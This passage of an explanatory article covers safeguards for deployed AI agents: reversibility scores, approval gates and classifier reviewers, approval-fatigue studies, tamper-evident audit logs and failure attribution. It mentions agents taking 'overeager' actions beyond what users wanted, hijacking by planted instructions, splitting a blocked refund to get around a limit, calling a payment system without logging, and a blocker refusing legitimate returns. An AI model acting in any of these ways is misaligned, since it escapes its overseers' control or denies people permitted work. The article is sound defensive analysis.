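- If another tool can only partly make up for the effect, the score is the weight × (1 − the loss that remains).
- If the action uses something up for good or reaches the outside world, as an email does, it scores 0.

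A sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and POLAR refuses the call if that score is below 0.80. Suppose an airline's agent wants to change a passenger's seat, flight and baggage. The passenger can have the old seat back, so that step scores 1.0. The agent can rebook the old flight at a price, so that step has a weight of 0.9 and a loss of 0.2, and scores 0.9 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.72. The agent can remove the extra bag while the booking remains open, so that step scores 0.95. The sequence therefore scores 0.72, and POLAR refuses the call and reports the flight change as the reason.

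The average of these scores is 0.89, which would have passed. Using the minimum prevents two steps that are easy to undo from hiding one that is hard to undo. It is less suitable for long sequences, because ten steps that score 0.85 each would pass. If 0.85 were the probability that each step could be undone, all ten could be undone only about 20% of the time. POLAR's scores are an expert's judgements rather than probabilities, and the software doesn't test whether the inverse sequence works.

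Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on the airline, retail and telecom tasks in τ²-bench, which gives 18 pairs of model and domain. Average reward, which measures task success from 0 to 1, improved in only 8 of them. The largest gains, between 0.11 and 0.18, were for the four weaker models on airline tasks. The two models that did best on airline tasks without POLAR did worse with it in five of their six pairs. One of them, gpt-oss-120B, fell from 0.455 to 0.213 in retail.

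The retail results are a warning that the refund agent could be blocked from taking the right action because it is hard to undo. POLAR's entries treat the return of a delivered item as an effect on the outside world, so a return scores 0. POLAR blocked gpt-oss-120B's attempts to process a return 150 times. Customers had often asked for those returns, and a shop can't use an agent that won't accept them.

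Even the improvement in airline tasks may have little to do with the search. In a test with one of the weaker models, the researchers restricted POLAR to exact inverses. The airline tools have none, so this version blocked almost every change. It improved the reward by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version. A weak agent that often makes wrong changes may score better simply because fewer of them go through.

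Kang and colleagues acknowledge that reward doesn't measure harm prevented, and that they haven't shown POLAR to be better than a crude blocker. They built a version that asks the customer for consent instead of refusing, but their records were too incomplete to compare it with the others. For a retailer, asking someone before taking an action that is hard to undo seems better than refusing outright.

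### The reversibility ratio

A deployer might also want one number for a whole task. Zhai and colleagues define the reversibility ratio as

ρ = (tools that change nothing or have exactly reversible effects) ÷ (all tools available for the task)

ρ is used to describe how easily an agent can adapt when a user changes the request halfway through. The refund agent has three tools, and only the order lookup qualifies, so its ρ is 1/3.

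Adding reversible tools raises the ratio without making the agent any safer. If the retailer gave the agent ten more lookup tools, ρ would rise to 11/13, or about 0.85, but the refunds and emails would stay the same. Zhai and colleagues infer that, on average, at least (1 − ρ)n out of n actions will cause unavoidable losses if the user changes course. This inference holds only if the agent uses all its tools about equally often. For deployment decisions, the share of calls that are reversible is more informative than the share of tools, and the number and size of the irreversible calls matter more than either.

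They argue more usefully that a deployer that wants more reversible work has to change the tools or the order of the steps, because no improvement in the model can unsend an email. It can add a way to cancel, or leave the irreversible step until last. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* classes drafting an email for a person as fully reversible, because nothing has left the company yet. It also points out that an unsupervised agent that can only read is less risky, judged by its actions alone, than one that drafts wire transfers for a person to approve with one click.

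### Hard cases

Suppose the retailer's agent announces the wrong discount on social media and deletes the post two minutes later. Deleting the post restores the retailer's page, but customers may already have read the offer, copied it or placed an order because of it, so publishing the post was R4. It would be R4 even if nobody saw it, because the retailer has to classify the action before the post goes out and can't know who will see it.

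Closing a browser tab is harder to classify because whether it can be undone depends on what was in the tab. Waghmare and Sufi typed drafts into test pages, closed the tabs and tried to get the text back. Restoring the tab recovered unsaved text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Unsaved text in an editor with formatting was lost in all three browsers. If the page saved every keystroke locally, all the text returned in all three. The researchers tested the browsers in different ways, so the browser itself may not explain the differences.

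The registry labels closing a tab R3, but no single label fits all these results. The agent may also be unable to tell whether a page has saved a draft. A deployer could require agents to leave tabs open, or treat closing a tab as restorable only on websites where it has tested recovery.

Scale causes a different problem, because a class describes only one call. If an agent wrongly changes the delivery addresses of 50,000 customers and the retailer has a copy of every old address, each change looks like R1. But at one correction a second, restoring them all takes almost 14 hours. During that time couriers may deliver parcels to the wrong homes, and restoring the database doesn't undo that harm.

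Repetition also makes at least one error more likely. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) gives the probability of at least one harmful action in T steps as 1 − (1 − h)^T, where h is the probability at each step. If h is one in 100,000, the probability over 50,000 steps is about 39%. The same work estimates expected harm by multiplying this probability by the severity of the harm and by its "blast radius", the number of records, accounts or dollars within reach. The formula is useful because it treats scale as a separate factor, although h is hard to estimate for rare failures.

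The deployer can't count on the agent to notice the scale of its actions, meaning how many people or things they affect. *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) changed one feature of a risky situation at a time and tested how 20 models responded. It treated scale as separate from reversibility, and changes to scale were among those that produced particularly high rates of unsafe actions.

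Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, simulate what happens when every action passes its own check but nobody checks the total. A company has 50 purchasing agents, each allowed to place orders of up to $50,000, and can tolerate a total exposure of $250,000 in a day. News of a price rise prompts all the agents to buy at once. The checks approved every order, and in all 300 simulated runs the company exceeded its limit, with exposure averaging 2.4 times the limit. With 1,000 agents and the same limit, exposure was 48 times the limit.

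The proposed remedy is a shared budget. Before each action, software outside the agents estimates how much loss would remain after recovery, charges that amount to the company's account and blocks the action if the account would exceed its limit. In the simulation, the company loses an average of 25% of an order's value after recovery, but the software charges 52% to allow for bad cases. A $15,000 order therefore uses $7,800 of the budget, and $250,000 covers about 32 such orders. This kept every run within the limit but let through only 14% of the orders prompted by the price rise. A mechanism that halted all the agents once losses reached the limit did worse. When losses were reported late, they reached 2.2 times the limit because the orders had already gone out.

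The retailer could use such a budget for refunds, deducting less for a refund it can still cancel than for one it has paid. However, Mohammadi and Bindschaedler found that real losses can still exceed the limit if someone puts an action in the wrong class, or if one event makes many recoveries fail together.

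## Approval before an action, by people and by software

An approval gate is a check that a tool call must pass before it runs. Deployers can use a reversibility class or a budget to decide which calls need approval, but a person or a program still has to tell the good calls from the bad. People seem to be worse at this than many deployers assume, at least when they do it often.

### How a gate decides

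When the agent proposes a call, the software around it holds the call and applies fixed rules. Anthropic's Claude Code checks "deny" rules first, then "ask" rules, then "allow" rules, and applies the first one that matches. A broad permission therefore can't override a narrow prohibition. A retailer could deny refunds over $100, ask for approval of every email and allow all order lookups.

Calls that no rule settles go to a reviewer. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, a human reviewer can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the rest of the session. The second option saves time, but it applies one decision to later calls that the reviewer hasn't seen.

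The reviewer can also be a classifier, a second AI model that allows or blocks tool calls. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, describes three tiers of approval. Read-only tools and calls that the user has approved in advance pass automatically. Edits to files inside the project also pass, because the user can review them later in the version history. Everything else goes to the classifier, which first makes a quick yes-or-no check that leans towards blocking, then reasons more carefully about whatever that check flagged.

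### What the reviewer sees

Anthropic's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve an action. It also removes the results that tools return, because attackers can plant instructions there. These removals leave the classifier with less context. If the refund agent proposed paying $40 for order 512, a classifier of this kind could not check whether the kettle cost $40, because it would not have the order record.

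OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a reviewer for Codex that also sees relevant tool results and the agent's visible messages, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. Such a reviewer could check the price of the kettle, but a manipulative message from a customer could also reach it.

People often have less information to judge by. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that problems with user review contributed to the incidents in 105 of 290 reports. In 80 of those reports, users had let actions run without a prompt, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information. For example, a prompt may name a script without showing what the script does.

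Better approval prompts help. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of which broke the user's instructions. In one scenario, the user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals, and the agent makes a request that looks fine on its own, to send the auditor a file it has built from the raw invoices.

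| What the volunteer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

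Most of the improvement came from adding information. The further gain from organising it was 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, but this is uncertain because the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. The fullest prompt also took twice as long to answer as the shortest. For a retailer that approves 1,000 emails a day, the fullest prompt would take about 9 hours of work and the shortest about 4.5.

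Software can also check an action's consequences before approving it. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran each command in an isolated copy of the agent's workspace and had a classifier judge the effects. The software kept the result if the classifier approved it and restored the earlier state if not. On one benchmark, 6.7% of tasks ended in harm, compared with at least 14.8% under six existing systems. The method suits actions whose effects stay inside the copy, so it can't show, for example, how a customer will react to an email.

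### What happens after a refusal

When Claude Code's classifier blocks a call, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way and not to work around the block. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the software hands over to a person, or ends the run if no person is available. Codex stops after three refusals in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews. The user can then approve one retry of the exact action refused, but the reviewer checks it again and may refuse it again.

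*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the process with figures from inside OpenAI. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed within a sandbox, a closed-off environment where the agent needs no approval. Manual approval would have interrupted someone for each of the other 720. The reviewer examined these instead and refused seven. The agent found a safer way to continue in four cases and asked the user in three.

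A refusal can also lead the agent to look for a way around the rule. If the retailer's gate rejects a $150 refund, the agent might try two refunds of $75. A fixed limit on total refunds per order would stop the second refund.

### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop examining requests after approving many of them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners about how they handled permission requests. Respondents could choose several answers, and 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Because these answers are self-reported, the practitioners were probably less careful than they said.

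In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts. That rate doesn't by itself prove carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of calls if 99% were safe. The ways users avoided the prompts are more telling. About 62% had either used a mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started in the mode that skips checks. Trębacz and colleagues argue that frequent prompts can make a system less secure because frustrated users switch the protection off or write rules so broad that almost anything passes.

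Even people who want to check their agents' work have limited attention for it. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that the company's non-technical staff would need half the working week to read everything their agents produced.

### The study of 1,053 testers

Anthropic bases its case for replacing most prompts with a classifier largely on an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. They did coding work in a test environment and approved or refused prompts along the way. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

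The testers refused 143 of the dangerous commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 that a tester had approved, while testers refused only six that the classifier allowed. The rest follows by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

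Requiring both the classifier's and a tester's approval would have stopped 943 commands, six more than the classifier alone. The tired testers added little because they refused only 5% of the commands that the classifier missed, compared with about 15% of those it blocked.

Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's refusal rate stayed flat. The testers' decline looks like fatigue, but fatigue can't be the main reason they did so badly, because they approved about 83% of dangerous commands even early on. They may not have understood the commands, or may not have cared what happened to a test environment.

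That second possibility is the experiment's most serious weakness, because a developer whose own database is at risk has more reason to read the prompt. Anthropic was also evaluating its own product in an article announcing that the product would become the default, although an outside vendor recruited the testers and recorded their choices. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the dangerous prompt appeared, so the testers who saw it late may have differed from those who saw it early. And "clearly dangerous" commands may be easier for a classifier to judge than the ambiguous ones that arise in real work. These weaknesses make the 13.6% a poor estimate of how developers behave on their own systems. But they would have to account for a sixfold gap for routine human approval to be as good as the classifier at stopping obvious dangers.

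People did much better in a preregistered experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those seven. They saw few prompts, written in plain language, and should have refused a large share of them, whereas Anthropic's testers had to notice one bad prompt among many routine ones.

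Yan's results also cast doubt on the idea that fewer prompts produce better decisions. In a second group, a model approved eight harmless actions and left ten for the participant to decide. Participants blocked 53.9% of the overreaching actions, slightly less than the first group. A third group set rules in advance, choosing "ask me" for 114 of 140, and then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about.

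The earlier refund calculation assumed that an approver stops 90% of errors. If the approver stops only 13.6% and errors can't be corrected, each action is worth −$1.59, compared with −$1.00 without an approver. At Yan's 59.6%, each action is worth −$0.21. The approver has to stop a third of errors to cover the $1 cost of approval, and two-thirds before the task is worth giving to the agent. Neither experiment measured errors in refunds, but a retailer shouldn't assume 90% without checking.

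### Plans

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before starting work, compared with 3% of individual permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more. That is probably right, though users often reject a plan in order to revise it, since one of the options lets them keep planning and tell Claude what to change. The rejection rate is evidence that users engage with plans, but it doesn't show whether they would notice a dangerous one.

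A person who reviews a plan may not be independent of the agent that wrote it. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 50 experienced analysts studied data with an AI agent. On each of several decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The analysts followed the agent on 86% of the analytical decisions, where chance would give 50%. Following it was not a mistake, since both options were reasonable. But an employee who approves a refund agent's plan after reading the agent's arguments may be adding less judgement than the retailer thinks.

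### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026. Its safety systems had flagged the sessions, which came from accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm meant a score of at least 7 out of 10, a level that includes deleting rows from a live database. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode, and there was a gap at every severity level Anthropic tested.

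Unlike the testers, these users were doing real work. But the percentages apply only to flagged sessions, so the result could reverse if auto-mode sessions are flagged more often. Suppose the safety systems flag 10 of every 1,000 manual sessions and 30 of every 1,000 auto-mode sessions. Serious harm would then occur in 0.63 of every 1,000 manual sessions and 0.72 of every 1,000 auto-mode sessions. The actual flagging rates could well differ between the two modes, because the agent works for much longer without interruption in auto mode and so has more chances in each session to do something suspicious.

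Users also chose their own mode. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), Anthropic's account of three customers, describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who turns off auto mode and checks each call by hand when he works on production infrastructure. If many people do the same, manual sessions will contain more serious harm simply because they contain more dangerous work. The bias could also run the other way, if cautious people prefer manual approval. Without random assignment, the 6.3% and 2.4% can't show which mode is safer.

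### How often classifiers are wrong

Another estimate of the classifier's accuracy, besides the 89%, comes from March 2026, when Anthropic tested it on 52 real "overeager" actions, in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted. The classifier missed 17% of them, or about nine. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented.

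The two-stage design misses more overeager actions than the quick first check alone, but it interrupts less often. The first check missed only 6.6% of the overeager actions but blocked 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's staff. Adding the second stage cut false blocks to 0.4% and raised misses to 17%. A retailer could choose a different balance for its refund agent, since a false block takes up a few minutes of an employee's time.

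In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) found a much higher miss rate in an independent stress test with deliberately ambiguous tasks. They attribute the difference to the workload and don't think it contradicts Anthropic's figure. Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier. In a pilot with the AI safety company Apollo Research, the classifier's miss rate on synthetic attacks fell from 12% to 7%, although Anthropic had used some of those attacks to improve it. OpenAI's reviewer missed 9.7% of synthetic overeager actions. The test sets differ too much to rank the products by these numbers.

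Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test whether planted instructions could hijack agents. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without the extra safeguards, so the models themselves seem to have prevented most of the hijacking, and the test provides little evidence of how well the classifier works.

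### What a person should still approve

Some people regard human approval as a necessary safeguard. The user knows what they meant, whereas a classifier has to infer it, and the deployer remains responsible for the result. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that testers misled OpenAI's reviewer into approving commands, and they don't expect such systems to offer guarantees. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) examined five commercial agents and found that users often had to choose between constant prompts and an AI reviewer that gave them little insight or control. If thousands of companies use one classifier, a single flaw can let the same harmful action through at all of them, whereas their employees' mistakes are less likely to coincide.

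The opposing view is that people who are asked for approval frequently start giving it out of habit, so deployers should reserve it for plans and irreversible actions. The evidence favours this view for routine calls. It doesn't show that a classifier beats a careful human reviewer, because none of Anthropic's comparisons isolated careful review. In March Anthropic wrote that auto mode was no "drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure", and in August it still recommended that users review high-stakes production changes themselves. It has since made auto mode the default for interactive sessions on every plan, while warning in its documentation that the mode doesn't guarantee safety.

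Some of Anthropic's customers also exclude messages to other people from automatic approval. Vorwerck describes an engineering manager at Garner Health who configured auto mode not to approve Slack messages or emails because he doesn't want Claude to speak to others on his behalf. The students who objected to OpenClaw's unapproved email had much the same reaction.

The programmer Simon Willison replied to the August study on his blog the next day. He accepted that confirmation fatigue is real and that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he pointed out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have got through, and he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about hijacking. He preferred to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm if someone misdirected them.

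For the refund agent, approving every email would mean 1,000 approvals a day, more than enough for approving to become a habit. If the retailer uses automatic receipts for simple returns, only about 100 emails a day, those about disputes, need approval. At 33 seconds each, they take less than an hour in total, and several employees can share them. The retailer can also occasionally add a deliberately wrong email to the queue, set software to block it from being sent, and count how many of these emails the employees catch. The retailer could then replace the assumed 90% with a rate measured on its own staff.

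## Records of what an agent did

Approval doesn't stop every error, so a deployer must also be able to find out what its agent did. The retailer's chances of noticing an error in time (d) and of then correcting it (r) both depend on the audit trail.

### What an entry has to contain

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes an audit trail that is chronological and tamper-evident, and that links technical events, such as the release of a new model version, to the people who approved them. A record is tamper-evident if a later reader can detect that it was changed, even if nothing prevented the change.

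Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, apply the idea to individual tool calls. For each call, their software records what the agent proposed, which rules checked it, who approved it, what ran, what changed, what the agent had read, which software versions were running and who had delegated the task. For the refund on the cracked kettle, an entry along these lines might look like this:

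| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Entry and time | 2,047; 16 November 2026, 10:32:07 |
| Authorised by | Head of customer service; refunds of up to $100 |
| Agent | Refund agent, release 3.2, with the name and version of its model |
| Instruction | Settle complaint 8841 under the returns policy |
| Inputs read | Customer's message; order 512 (kettle, $40, delivered three days ago); returns policy, version 7 |
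| Tool call | Refund order 512, amount $40 |
| Approval | Allowed by the rule for refunds of up to $100; no person involved |
| Result | Payment system accepted refund P-771 and will send it at 11:32 |
| Means of undoing it | Cancel P-771 before 11:32; after that, write off up to $40 |
| Fingerprints | Of the previous entry and of this one |

If the retailer finds a second $40 refund for order 512, entries like this help it work out the cause. Different complaint numbers suggest that the customer wrote twice. Matching numbers and a first result of "no reply from the payment system" suggest that the agent tried again. Otherwise, an employee can search the customer's message for a planted instruction. A customer can ask for a refund but has no authority to order one, which is a good reason to record the instruction and the inputs separately.

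Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge that an audit trail can show the order of events but not that one event caused another. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave the model's reasoning out of the record, partly for privacy, so the agent's stated reasons would have to come from elsewhere.

A version number is useful only if the retailer has kept a copy of that version. Ojewale and colleagues imagine a bank whose chatbot recommended an unsuitable mortgage months ago. To investigate, the bank needs to know which model was running, what instructions it had, and who had approved them. Companies often keep these facts in separate configuration files and email threads. Ojewale and colleagues propose a trail that records every change to the system, with the approver and the reason, in the same log as the system's activity.

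The software should also write part of the entry before the call runs. If it waited for the result, a crash in between could leave a payment with no entry. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) describes an experimental control system that writes separate records when it decides whether to allow an action, runs it, receives the result and closes the case. If an action has a record of running but no result, somebody needs to look into it.

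### Whose authority the agent used

If an agent that issues refunds works through an employee's account, its refunds may look the same as the employee's in the log. The agent therefore needs its own identity, and the log needs to link that identity to the people the agent acts for.

In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) trace authority through five layers: the person whose request starts the work, the deployer, the main agent, any agents it delegates to, and the tool that carries out the action. They argue that every consequential action should be traceable to a person, stay within what that person delegated and be open to challenge afterwards. In their review, few documented deployments reliably met all three.

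Suppose the refund agent sends the customer's photograph of the kettle to a second agent that assesses damage. The second agent should be able to see the photograph but not pay refunds. Its log entry should include the refund agent's name, the limits of the task and the fingerprint of the entry where the refund agent delegated the task. A reader can then follow the entries back to the employee who set the $100 limit.

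Bindschaedler and colleagues also recommend that a person's approval carry a digital signature tied to the exact action. Without one, any program with access to the log could have written the approver's name.

### How a hash chain reveals changes

A hash function, H, turns any text into a short fingerprint of fixed length. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, and even a tiny change gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, finding two texts that share a fingerprint is practically impossible. In a hash chain, each entry's fingerprint also covers the fingerprint before it:

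h(i) = H(h(i−1), entry i)

The first entry has no predecessor, so the software uses a fixed starting value for h(0).

Suppose a log has four entries, and someone changes the amount in the second from $40 to $14. An auditor then recalculates all the fingerprints from the start. The fingerprints below are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Entry | Stored fingerprint | Recalculated fingerprint | Match? |
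|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read order 512 | 7c1e | 7c1e | Yes |
| 2. Refund ~~$40~~ $14 | a94b | 03f2 | No |
| 3. Email the customer | 5d60 | e817 | No |
| 4. Read order 513 | 1fb8 | 6ac9 | No |

The wording of entries 3 and 4 hasn't changed, but their fingerprints no longer match because each calculation now starts from a different value. The changed entry is the first one whose fingerprint doesn't match.

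The forger could replace the stored a94b with 03f2, but entry 3 would still fail the check. To make the whole log pass, the forger has to replace the last three fingerprints, which takes a computer a fraction of a second. A hash chain on its own therefore offers little protection against someone who controls the whole log.

The remedy is to keep a fingerprint somewhere the forger can't reach. If the retailer had sent 1fb8 to its accountants the night before, they would see that the forged chain ends in 6ac9 instead of 1fb8. One fingerprint covers every entry before it, so the accountants don't need to hold the log or see any customer's data. But the forger can still rewrite entries added since the retailer last sent a fingerprint without being detected.

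A chain cannot reveal an action that nobody logged. If the agent found a way to call the payment system directly, the log would still be consistent, but it would be incomplete. Bindschaedler and colleagues call this a basic limit of audit by software. The best check is probably a record that someone else keeps. If the payment company's statement lists 1,003 refunds and the log lists 1,000, the retailer knows that three are missing from the log.

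### Cost and detection

Agent Flight Recorder adds two layers to a hash chain. It seals entries in groups, usually of 100, and calculates one fingerprint for each group. It then publishes these fingerprints on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single company controls.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested it on simulated agents making up to 10,000 tool calls. The full system took a median of 47.6 microseconds and stored 512 bytes per entry, compared with 20.3 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain log. At 1,000 complaints a day, the refund agent makes about 3,000 calls, so logging them would take about a seventh of a second and 1.5 megabytes. Sealing a group takes longer, about 30 milliseconds, but would happen only 30 times a day.

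The researchers estimate that publishing fingerprints for 100,000 entries would cost $2.30 on a cheap network built on top of the Ethereum blockchain, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself. For the refund agent, the cheap network would cost about seven cents a day. The agent would publish a fingerprint every 48 minutes on average, and someone could rewrite entries added since the last fingerprint without being detected.

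The researchers also tampered with a 10,000-entry log at ten positions. The table shows how often each version of the system detected the change.

| Type of tampering | Plain log | Hash chain | Chain and groups | Chain, groups and published fingerprints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Changing the order | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
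| Keeping two versions of the log | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain missed changes to the last entry because no later entry held its fingerprint. It also couldn't reveal that someone had kept two versions of the log, for instance one for the retailer and another for a regulator, because each version was internally consistent. Rebuilding the chain after editing an entry would have defeated the second version of the system and probably the third, so the simulated forger evidently didn't do this. The 100% in the third column therefore applies to a forger who edits an entry without rebuilding the chain.

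Bindschaedler and colleagues say that internal audits don't need a blockchain, because a hash chain on storage that nobody can overwrite is enough. They see a case for a blockchain when organisations in a dispute haven't agreed on a neutral party to hold the hashes. They didn't test the cheaper alternatives to a blockchain.

Clear fields in a log may help investigators more than the cryptography does. In one simulated attack, the researchers searched for the record of a safety rule check on a destructive command. A text search of the plain log returned 79 matches, only one of them correct, while a search by field returned only the correct one. The researchers had designed both the attack and the searches, so a real investigation would probably go less smoothly.

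### Entries lost under load

Tamper-evidence is of little use if the log loses entries by accident. When Jing's control system handled one action at a time, its log held all the records it should. When several programs wrote to the log at once, entries disappeared without any warning:

| Programs writing at once | Entries lost |
|---|---|
| 2 | 9.66% |
| 4 | 21.93% |
| 8 | 31.32% |

To prevent log entries from being lost when several programs write at once, Jing added a lock that lets only one program write at a time. No entries were lost in five repeated tests with up to eight programs, but each write took about 4.5 times as long. Without the lock, a hash chain built from the entries that reached the file would not have revealed the missing ones. Agent Flight Recorder avoids simultaneous writes by sending every entry through a single writer.

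Some entries in Jing's tests were also damaged. The software that read the log skipped them without reporting an error, so a separate check was needed to count them. A retailer that tests its logging with one complaint at a time could easily miss both problems until the Christmas rush.

Looking up entries also became slower as the log grew. With 50,000 lines, finding a recent entry took 164 milliseconds and finding the oldest took 676. Reading the log backwards cut these times to 0.83 and 228 milliseconds. The refund agent would reach 50,000 entries in about 17 days, so the retailer would need an index for its log. Jing worked alone and tested one system on one Windows computer, so the exact figures won't carry over to other systems. But the faults are ordinary, and any deployer can test for them.

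### Finding the decisive mistake

Failures can be hard to find even in a complete log. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) describes a monitor that learns from successful runs and flags unusual ones. If 1% of runs fail and the monitor flags 10% of the good ones, only about 6% of its alerts are real failures. If the agent handles 1,000 complaints a day, an employee would get about 105 alerts, about six of them real, and the monitor would miss about four failures. The researchers recommend using it to rank runs for human review. The monitor needs access to the model's internal states, which a company that rents a model usually doesn't have.

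Once the retailer knows that a run failed, it has to find the step that caused the failure. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When*, define the decisive mistake as the earliest one whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. They collected 184 logs of failed runs, mostly by teams of AI agents, and had three experts find the decisive mistake in each. This took 84 hours in total, about 27 minutes per log, and the experts were initially unsure of 15–30% of their answers.

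The researchers then asked language models to do the same job. The models read the whole log at once, went through it step by step, or repeatedly split it in half and chose the half they judged to contain the mistake. The best accuracy was 53.5% for naming the agent responsible and 14.2% for naming the step.

Results on these logs have improved a lot. The table shows the best scores for naming the exact step in short logs (9 steps on average) and long logs (29 steps on average).

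| | Short logs | Long logs |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 2025 | 25.5% | 8.8% |
| *FALAT*, June 2026 | 46.0% | 29.1% |
| Zheng and colleagues, October 2026 | 52.4% | 39.3% |

*FALAT* (2026) describes a method that traces how later steps depend on earlier ones. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that by October, newer models did better without this method when asked directly which step caused the failure. GPT-5.6 Terra did best on the short logs and Claude Opus 4.8 on the long ones. The 39.3% appears to be 11 logs out of 28, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 24% to 58%. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a best score of 45% on 126 of the short logs, where random guessing gives 12%.

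A model's internal states may contain more information about a failure than its answers do. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple program to predict the faulty step from the internal states of Qwen 7B, a small open model. The program was right for 47.6% of the short logs, while the model's own answers were right for at most 14.3%. But the program learned from labelled examples, so it may partly have learned the experts' labelling habits.

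Such habits can badly distort scores. Naagarajan and Streif found three sets of failed customer-service runs in which always naming the last step as the point of failure, without reading the run, was right 67% to 96% of the time. In most of these failures the agent had just given up, and the researchers had labelled the point where it stopped. When they replayed 596 failed runs by one small model, only 66 (11%) had a step after which success was impossible. For those 66, naming the last step did little better than chance.

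*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) reports a similar flaw in another test, where researchers had planted the errors. In one part of the test, the agent's written reasoning always stopped at the faulty step, so picking the last step with any reasoning identified the faulty step 99.7% of the time. High scores on such tests are poor evidence that a model can diagnose real failures. And if the refund agent never answers a complaint, the log may contain no decisive mistake to find.

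Agents that work for hours produce far longer logs. In *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem*, Raj, Lee and colleagues (2026) collected 50 failed runs with a median length of 286,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read), longer than most novels. Claude Opus 4.8, asked to identify the type of the first serious error, scored 0.471 out of 1 on a measure that penalizes both missed and wrong answers. Its score rose to 0.608 when the researchers repeatedly told it to look for evidence it hadn't yet examined, but only to 0.479 when they just asked it to reconsider.

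The same prompting made results worse on short logs, where the model had already read almost everything and tended to abandon correct answers. It made no difference for the longest third of the 50 logs. Finding the exact place of an error was much harder than naming its type, with a best score of 24% in a separate set of research tasks. Raj and colleagues add that people's answers for such long logs are uncertain.

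A deployer can therefore use a model to suggest where a run went wrong, but should test the suggestion. The deployer can correct the suspected step in a copy of the system and see whether the rest of the run succeeds, a test that follows the definition Zhang and colleagues use. This is possible only if the log holds the inputs and versions needed to repeat the run. The refund agent makes three calls per complaint, so an employee can read the whole log of a run in a minute. Long runs are harder to investigate, which is a reason to divide an agent's work into short ones.

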